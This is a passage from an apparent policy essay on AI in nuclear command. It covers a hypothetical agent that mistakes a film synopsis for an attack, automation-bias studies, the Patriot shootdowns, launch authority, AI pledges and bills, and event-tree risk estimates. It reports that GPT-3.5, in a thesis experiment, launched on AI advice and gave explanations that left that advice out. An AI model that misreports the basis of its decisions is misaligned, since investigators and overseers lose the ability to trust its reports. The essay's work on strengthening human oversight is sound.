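The wording on the screen also matters. In 1983, the Soviet warning system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov, although the satellites had measured only a flash. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that displaying "flash" instead would have reduced the risk of his trusting the machine too much. An equivalent message in the Chicago query would be "web page found, contents unverified".

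Suppose the officer can open the page but has ten seconds to answer. He sees a paragraph about a missile and approves. A real missile's flight time would limit how long he could take to decide, but here the deadline comes from a film plot and a rule in the software. In the article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams doubts that human control means much if AI has shortened the timeline so far that people must rely on AI to keep up.

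An officer with plenty of time might still misjudge the page if he doesn't know that the agent searches the public web, or that encyclopedias describe plots in the present tense. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of understanding matters. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. People caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors with figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference.

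The Chicago mistake is most like the errors that people caught 31% of the time, because to catch it the officer has to know what sort of page counts as evidence of an attack.

Recognising the film doesn't help if the officer can't refuse the request. The screen might offer only "approve" and "remind me in 30 seconds", or his refusal might pass the request to a colleague who sees the original message without his objection. A refusal has to stop the process, and whoever looks at the case next has to see the reason for it. Adding a second officer, as under the two-person rule, wouldn't help if both see the same four words.

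Finally, the officer may recognise the film, have a button marked "refuse", and still be afraid to press it. According to Messmer, Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol. Concern for his career pushes an officer towards approval, because he has followed procedure if he approves a false alert but failed his country if he refuses a true one. A rule could protect honest doubt at this stage, when the officer is judging whether an attack is happening and no one has given an order. Armed forces could still punish a crew that later disobeys a valid order, as they can reasonably insist on doing.

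### How readily people accept a machine's mistake

People with all these advantages may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which they act on the machine's wrong advice. Approving a launch because of the film plot would be an error of commission.

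They also quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the search agent may therefore not solve the problem, because officers who would check an agent that failed every day may stop checking one that has worked for two years.

The experiment closest to the Chicago query comes from an undergraduate thesis, in which 113 people took charge of the American response to five invented crises with North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. Some participants also received a risk assessment, based on the same indicators, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data.

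After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators didn't look especially dangerous, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Advice participants had received | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI advice that had included one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

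The groups were small, and the percentages correspond to about 11 launches in the group with reliable advice and three or four in each of the others. Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise, and nobody received the same advice from a human analyst, so some of the effect may be deference to any confident adviser. The launches were first strikes, whereas the rule in the Chicago query orders retaliation.

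The thesis also put two language models through the survey, ten times each in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without the AI advice, but with it GPT-4 launched in 40% of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90%. Both models are obsolete, but the result suggests that a second AI might be no better than a person at resisting confident AI advice. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and wrote that the warning indicators looked dangerous. An investigator who relied on that explanation would look for a fault in the indicators instead of the advice.

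Participants seem to have stopped trusting the AI too much after seeing it fail once. The experiment by Beck and colleagues makes that effect less certain. They showed some people three wrong suggestions at the start and others three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how carefully the two groups checked the rest. The results may differ because participants in the nuclear experiment were told how each crisis had turned out, while the people checking emissions figures had to notice the early errors themselves. If so, officers would need training that clearly shows them the system's failures.

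General training in AI is not enough to protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating a model's output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the harm in the three flawed ones was probably greater. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

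Long experience partly protects people from accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If the comparison holds at all, a colonel with decades in missile warning would probably do better than a new lieutenant but could still be wrong about half the time when the AI is wrong.

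Some experiments find a smaller effect. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who believed it came from a colleague, a difference of only about 0.3 of a mark. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers apparently found harsh AI suggestions more convincing than generous ones, which is a little worrying if an AI is reporting attacks.

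The best results come from the people most like the officer. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young people in nine countries who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

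Cadets were also more willing to change their answer if they had been told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true. An officer told that the Chicago alert came from a thoroughly tested system would have the same good reason to trust it, even though the alert was false.

Some changes to the display can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In a command centre, the light would turn red only if the other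 models recognised the film, and different models tend to be misled by the same passages.

Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. An agent explaining why it believed Chicago was under attack could quote its source accurately and at length even if the source was wrong, so a link to the source would be more useful than an explanation.

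### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Operators were on duty both times.

A British Tornado was the first, on the night of 22 March, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning.

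The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their display showed a symbol for a missile heading straight at them, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the power to hold fire, but they didn't have the information, time and training to recognise that they should.

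Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone switched them to ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the false target and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

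The officer was in the loop while the system was on standby, but the order to get ready put him on the loop without his realising. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Petrov's superiors, by contrast, had punished him after he overruled a machine.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, partly blamed a mismatch between the system and the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare identification error was likely to happen eventually. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The ratio is far more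 lopsided for nuclear warning systems, which have had no real attacks to detect so far.

The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley adds that officials often claim to have human control when they have little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. The Army later added incidents like these to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley thought the courses were still too short.

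### Refusing a true warning

People also reject machines that are right, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule that always favoured the human over the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

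In the West Point experiment, cadets and civilians both "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That number is hard to interpret because the researchers counted anyone who didn't switch answers as rejecting the advice and, judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their own answer. Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

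Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some of the bad and reject some of the good. General warnings to be more sceptical or more trusting only replace one error with the other. The officer needs evidence that differs between a real attack and a false alarm, such as a radar track or the title of a film.

### Does slower confirmation weaken deterrence?

A careful check takes time and will sometimes stop a justified response. After the F-18 was lost, for example, the Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for approval to come in time. Hawley thought that the decision took the Patriots out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriots' missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles they engaged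 caused damage or deaths.

The same argument is used to support launching nuclear weapons on warning, since an enemy may be tempted to strike first if it expects a slow or hesitant reply. But air defence is a poor comparison, because an interceptor that waits too long misses its target, while a country can still retaliate later if some of its weapons survive. A mistaken nuclear strike would also be a much greater disaster than a mistaken interception.

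An officer who can stop false alarms can also refuse real ones. Suppose the officer stops 90% of false alarms but wrongly refuses 10% of true ones. This rough calculation uses the invented sensors from the earlier base-rate example, which together detect 81% of real attacks, and assumes one real attack in 10 million moments. The share of real attacks that are both detected and confirmed would then fall from 81% to about 73%.

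| Expected number per 10 million moments | Without the officer | With the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt retaliation to a real attack | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Launches on a false alarm, independent sensors | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Launches on a false alarm, sensors with a shared fault | 100 | 10 |

An enemy would face a 73% chance of prompt retaliation instead of 81%, and surviving submarines could still strike back later. A government deterred by the higher figure would very likely be deterred by the lower one too. In return, the officer prevents nine out of ten launches that false alarms would otherwise cause. The result in the last row is still terrible, because even a good officer can't make up for sensors that fail together. In a crisis, when more of the alarms may be true, wrongful refusals would do more harm.

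Deterrence also depends on the enemy believing that it will be safe if it does not attack. A country that might be destroyed because of a film synopsis has less reason to hold back and more reason to disable the other side's weapons first. Automation makes retaliation after a real attack more certain, but it weakens that reassurance if it also makes a launch in response to a false alarm more likely.

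AI might ease the conflict between speed and care. Messmer suggests that faster analysis of warning data could give leaders more time to decide. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing people's role in them, probably outweigh the benefits. The two positions are compatible if the time software saves goes to the people doing the checking. If a program identifies a launch two minutes sooner, commanders can give the officer two more minutes to examine the evidence or demand his answer two minutes earlier.

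## Who may order a launch, and what the law says about AI

Two extra minutes can help an officer stop the Chicago launch only if his refusal counts. That depends on who may order a launch and what everyone else may do about a bad order. Nuclear states have mostly settled the first question, at least on paper. They are much vaguer about the second, and governments' pledges and laws on AI since 2022 answer only part of that question.

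### Authority, ability and the power to stop

Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. The ability to launch means having the codes, the keys and working equipment. A person can have the power to stop a launch either through a legal right to withhold consent or by holding a post whose action the launch requires.

The authority to order a launch and the ability to carry it out usually belong to different people. The American president has the authority but cannot fire a missile himself. A British submarine crew acting together could fire its missiles without an order or a code from London, so the government relies on the crew's discipline. In the Chicago query, the software can launch because engineers gave it valid codes, and nobody is stationed where they could stop it.

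An order can pass every authentication check and still be based on false information. On 20 February 1971, during a routine test, an operator at the warning centre in Colorado fed the wrong tape into a teleprinter. Radio and television stations across the United States received a message that the president had ordered normal programmes to stop. There was no emergency, but the message looked genuine because it carried the correct code word for the day, "hatefulness". The first attempts to cancel it lacked the right code word, which made them look suspect, and a valid cancellation took about 40 minutes.

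American officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but how much protection this offers is unclear. Retired General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told the Senate's November 2017 hearing on nuclear authority that if he doubted an order's legality, he would tell the president he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

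The duty would probably not help in the Chicago query. A crew can recognise some illegal orders from their content, such as an order to destroy a city for no military purpose. But an order to retaliate against a country that has apparently just attacked looks legal, and the crew can't see the evidence behind it.

Officials have also tried to create a power to stop a launch where the law gave them none. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, he told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House.

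### Who holds the authority in five countries

| Country | Who may order nuclear use | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | The defense secretary may help verify the order but has no veto |
| Russia | The president, under the published doctrine | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases. Outsiders disagree about whether one of them must concur |
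| China | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs | It is unclear whether the chairman can act alone |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister has named | Military officers verify the order and send it to the submarine on patrol |
| India | The Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs | An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its orders |

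Requiring a group to agree to a launch, as India does, gives more people a chance to ask where a report came from. It offers less protection if they all read the same summary from the agent.

China and India have also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, although India makes an exception for attacks with chemical or biological weapons. These promises don't protect against a mistaken belief that an attack has begun. If either country mistook a film synopsis for a report of a nuclear attack and launched, it would be using nuclear weapons first while everyone involved thought they were retaliating.

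### Authority given in advance

Before a war, a leader can give another person or a procedure the authority to launch under stated conditions. This delegated authority is meant for cases in which an attack has killed the leader or cut communications with the forces. One example was the Soviet preliminary command, described earlier with Perimeter, that let a reserve post act.

Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of Britain's four ballistic-missile submarines, saying what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The commander may open it only after establishing that this has happened. One of the tests is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A broadcast would be good evidence that the country had survived, but silence could have an ordinary cause, so a commander would need other evidence too. When a prime minister leaves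 office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

In May 1957, President Eisenhower approved a policy giving senior American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. They allowed certain commanders to use them if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or no way to reach him. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of the arrangement, which remained secret until the 1990s.

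According to declassified documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012, American plans in the 1960s called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The plans required this even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country was responsible. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers told him this was dangerous, and he approved instructions that allowed a more limited response.

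Eisenhower's commanders still had to judge whether the conditions applied. A commander who heard that Washington had been destroyed could check by telephone. The standing rule in the Chicago query replaces that judgement with a database entry. The plans of the 1960s also show that a standing instruction that is far too broad can stay in force for years, because nobody tests it until a crisis.

In September 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons but also includes a form of delegation. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. This provision is probably meant to discourage South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war, since South Korean plans openly include strikes on the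 North's leadership.

The law doesn't mention computers or AI, so "automatically" could mean that a machine launches the weapons or that officers are to fire without waiting for Kim. There is no public evidence of which arrangement North Korea has built, if it has built either.

The North Korean law's condition for a launch is more worrying than the word "automatically". Perimeter's sensors looked for nuclear explosions, but this law only requires the command system to be in danger, and someone or something has to decide that it is. Another article allows nuclear use when North Korea's leaders judge that an attack on them is imminent. A false report of a raid on Pyongyang might meet these conditions, though a plot summary about Chicago would not.

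### Who ordered the launch in the Chicago query?

The operator's search set off the launch, but she did not order it. She had no launch authority and didn't know that her search was connected to a weapon. Whoever wrote the standing rule, perhaps a staff officer or a contractor, also had no launch authority and only drafted it for someone else to approve.

The leader who approved the rule had the authority to order a launch. Whether he ordered this one depends on the rule's condition. If the condition was an attack on the country, it was never met, and the software fired without an order. If the condition was only an entry that reads "confirmed", it was met, and the launch followed his order.

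International trade has a similar arrangement. A bank that issues a letter of credit for a buyer promises to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents, such as a shipping receipt. The bank checks the documents, not the cargo. If a receipt is wrong but looks in order, the bank normally pays, and the buyer must reimburse it. The Chicago rule treats the database entry like the receipt and puts the leader in the buyer's position.

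The leader could protest that he had meant a real attack. That would be a good answer if he had given the instruction to a general, who would understand that it was about missiles and not about a word on a screen. Software can check only for the word, so a government that transfers the instruction from a general to a program changes what the leader has ordered, even if the wording stays the same.

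The leader is therefore responsible for the launch, along with the people who advised him to approve the rule, but nobody decided on the day to fire. This distinction would matter little to the country under attack. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their instructions.

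Most of the promises governments have made about AI are promises of human control over a decision. A government could argue that a human made that decision by approving the rule.

### What the pledges and laws would forbid

The next table shows how seven texts apply to two versions of the Chicago system. In the fully automatic version, the entry "confirmed" releases the order without a human decision. In the one-click version, the software picks a war plan and drafts the order, and an officer who sees only "attack confirmed, source verified" has ten seconds to press "approve". He has neither the time nor the outside information to check the claim properly.

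| Text | Legal force | Fully automatic version | One-click version |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Political pledge | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political pledge | Forbidden, unless approving the rule counts as control | Allowed |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy | Against the policy, though crews turning keys might satisfy the wording | Allowed |
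| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not binding | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Political understanding, known from a US official's account | Forbidden | Allowed |
| US bill S. 4113 | Not law | Forbidden if AI sends the order | Probably allowed |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Not law | Forbidden | Unclear |

### Promises between governments

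The 2022 statement is the oldest of these texts and in some ways the strictest. The United States, Britain and France issued it for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the steps before the decision. In the one-click version, the agent chooses the search, reads the result and writes the alert by itself, so no person controls the information the officer receives.

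The promise would also apply to software without AI, even a standing rule written as one line of ordinary code. But the three governments didn't define "control", "involvement" or "critical", so one of them could argue that people are involved in informing the officer because people built and maintain the search tool. That would be a strained reading, but no court or inspector has the job of rejecting it.

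The statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made on 16 November 2024 is narrower. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This doesn't cover the information used to make the decision, so an agent could write every report a leader reads without breaching the pledge. The one-click version would also comply because an officer presses the button, although a critic could fairly say that the officer controls very little.

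The more natural reading of the pledge is that controlling a decision includes being able to change it once the facts come in. In the fully automatic version, a leader who approved the rule two years ago can't do that in the seconds between the entry and the order. A government could still claim that he exercised control when he signed the rule. The pledge would be clearer if the two presidents had promised that a person would decide after each warning.

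Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but looser understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's televised account of it. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI). He also said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

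Unlike the 2024 statement, the understanding also covers conventional operations. Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is plainly a major military action, so the fully automatic version would break the understanding. But "involved" is weaker than "control". The officer in the one-click version is involved, and the operator who typed the query arguably is too.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel would not prevent the Chicago mistake, but it might help one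 side explain a mistake to the other.

In a separate declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

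### Why nuclear states opposed the UN resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command. The first operative paragraph demands that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The second urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

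The second paragraph addresses the argument about advance approval. In the fully automatic version, the command system starts the process that ends in a launch, even if a leader signed the standing rule. The wording might also cover the one-click version, because the agent raises the alarm and drafts the order before anyone knows about either. A government could answer that the agent only proposes a launch and that the decision begins with the officer. The resolution doesn't define "initiate", "control" or "oversight".

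The preamble also comes closer to the Chicago query than any of the other texts. It expresses concern about "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs and understandings" that could lead to accidental nuclear use. The plot summary would count as "misleading", since it describes the film accurately. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that former military officials and other specialists had warned before the vote that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch.

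The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

France and Britain had already promised something very similar, and the resolution even quotes their 2022 pledge. (It doesn't credit the United States, which made the same one.) Their opposition therefore needs explaining. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sets out the reasons the governments gave:

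- France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar.
- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves.
- Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems, and that it overlooked differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

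The complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities for AI in disarmament, such as verifying that states have kept their commitments, but not in early warning, where software might reduce false alarms. But this is a weak reason to vote against human control, because the demand would not stop a state from using AI to filter radar data under supervision.

RSIS suspects that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems likely, because the three governments wrote the 2022 pledge and can interpret it themselves, while the resolution calls for them to publish their policies and tell other countries how they carry them out. The United States gave a blunter reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare quotes its delegation's warning against "a global governance regime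 designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

The resolution is not legally binding, even on the 118 states that supported it. Its main practical effect was to put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in September 2026.

### American law and the proposed ban

Only one of the seven texts is part of an act already in force, and it contains no ban. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, the U.S. Congress' *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, has two parts. The first is an opinion, which has no legal force. It welcomes AI for uses such as protecting early-warning networks and warns against letting it expose strategic weapons to compromise. The second is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three of these safeguards:

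- the functionality of weapons systems
- the validation of communications from command authorities
- the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use

On a literal reading, the Chicago system might leave all three intact. The missiles work, and the codes correctly show that the order came from the command centre. If crews turn the keys, they are taking positive human actions to carry out the order. But no human has decided to launch, and section 1638 is worded as if the president always makes that decision. Its drafters surely didn't intend to let a machine order a launch, but they wrote rules for protecting a president's decision and didn't address replacing it. The section also sets no penalty and requires no inspections.

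Two proposals would turn the policy into a prohibition. S. 4113, a Senate bill on the military's use of AI, would bar the Defense Department from using it "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces that idea to a bipartisan group in Congress that sought a similar ban in 2023.

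The choice between "execute" and "initiate" matters in the Chicago query. The language model finds the plot summary and fills in the entry. A line of ordinary code then sends the order, and crews fire the missiles. A lawyer for the department could argue that the AI never executed a launch, because it only wrote a word in a database. It is harder to argue that the AI had no part in the decision to initiate one. The committee's wording also covers autonomy as well as AI, so calling the standing rule ordinary software probably would not exempt it.

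The one-click version is a harder case. The department could say that the officer makes the decision and the AI only advises him. The committee's draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons and military AI, a phrase already in the Pentagon's own rules but not clearly defined there. The draft adds some specifics, including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how the system selected its targets. A court or an inspector could reasonably find that ten seconds and a four-word message fall short of that, though the phrase itself doesn't specify how many seconds would be enough.

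The ban would also still allow some nuclear uses of AI. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill that would prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that prohibition. Software could therefore still match the false report to a war plan and show the plan to an officer.

The wording of the restriction could still change. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, summarises the restriction in S. 4784, a defence bill for fiscal 2027, as one on using AI "to decide a nuclear launch". The full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the annual bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The newest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8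 December and is still a bill. The committee's ban will bind the Pentagon only if Congress keeps it in the final bill and the bill becomes law, and it would not bind any other country.

The law is also unsettled on how far the military can trust the companies that supply its AI models. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company has challenged the designation in court.

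The committee's draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This less noticed provision might do more about accidents like the Chicago query than the ban would. If an officer recognised the film and refused to approve the launch, the department would have to record the false entry where designers of other systems could learn from it, provided that the repository covered nuclear command and someone reported the error.

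## How likely the failures are to coincide

Nobody has published figures on how often a search returns a false report of attack, how often software accepts one, or how often an officer then approves it. A record of near misses would supply them. Until someone collects these figures, anyone who estimates the odds for the Chicago query has to invent the numbers. Estimating is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reason.

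### An event tree for the Chicago query

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of diagram that engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents. An event tree starts from a first mishap, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

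The Chicago query scenario is a chain of steps, so an event tree suits it. To find the chance of a launch, an analyst multiplies the probabilities along the branch where every safeguard fails. In this version of the system, an officer has to approve the launch. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | Chance | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs a search | 1,000 a day | 365,000 |
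| The search returns a false report of attack | 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 |
| The software takes the report as live | 1 in 100 | 0.365 |
| The entry meets the launch rule | 1 in 100 | 0.00365 |
| The officer approves | 1 in 100 | 0.0000365 |

The system would receive a false report every ten days, accept one every three years, and ask an officer to approve a launch about once in 270 years. The risk of a launch is about 4 in 100,000 a year, or one launch in 27,000 years. Together, the safeguards seem to make the system fairly safe, although none of them is especially good.

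### When safeguards fail for the same reason

Multiplying separate failure rates is sound only if the failures are independent, which means that the failure of one safeguard doesn't make the next more likely to fail. The general rule for two failures, A and B, is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the chance that B fails once A has failed. It equals B's ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent.

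Once the system is running, the officer sees only the false reports that have already fooled the software, and those are probably the most convincing ones. He may therefore miss more than the 1 in 100 given in the table, even if he caught 99 of 100 randomly chosen false reports in testing.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 out of 10,000 false reports have lost every sign that they are fiction. The software accepts those 100 and rejects the rest, and so does the officer, who reads the same excerpts. Tested separately, each fails 1 time in 100, so multiplying the two rates gives an expected one report in 10,000 that gets past both. In fact 100 do, so the officer adds no protection. This is a common-cause failure, like the computer fault that can produce false alarms from two sensors at once.

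Now suppose the officer sees only the machine's summary, "attack confirmed, source verified", and approves half the time. The last figure in the table rises from 0.0000365 to about 0.0018, or 1 in 550 a year. The risk is 50 times higher, even though the software is the same and the government can still truthfully say that a human approves every launch. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch rises from about 0.2% to about 9%.

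A crisis can weaken all the safeguards at once. People post more about missiles, commanders tell staff to accept weaker evidence, and officers have less time to decide. If each of the four probabilities in the original table were five times higher, the risk would be 625 times higher (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). One month of crisis would then carry about as much risk as 50 years of calm, and an average over quiet years would leave out nearly all of that risk.

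### Which link matters most

In a single chain like this one, halving any one of the probabilities halves the risk, but some probabilities can be reduced further than others.

| Change to the original example | Risk of launch per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 27,000 |
| The search returns a tenth as many false reports | 1 in 270,000 |
| The system runs ten times as many searches | 1 in 2,700 |
| The officer sees only the machine's summary | 1 in 550 |
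| Better search, but the officer sees only the summary | 1 in 5,500 |
| No launch rule | 0 |

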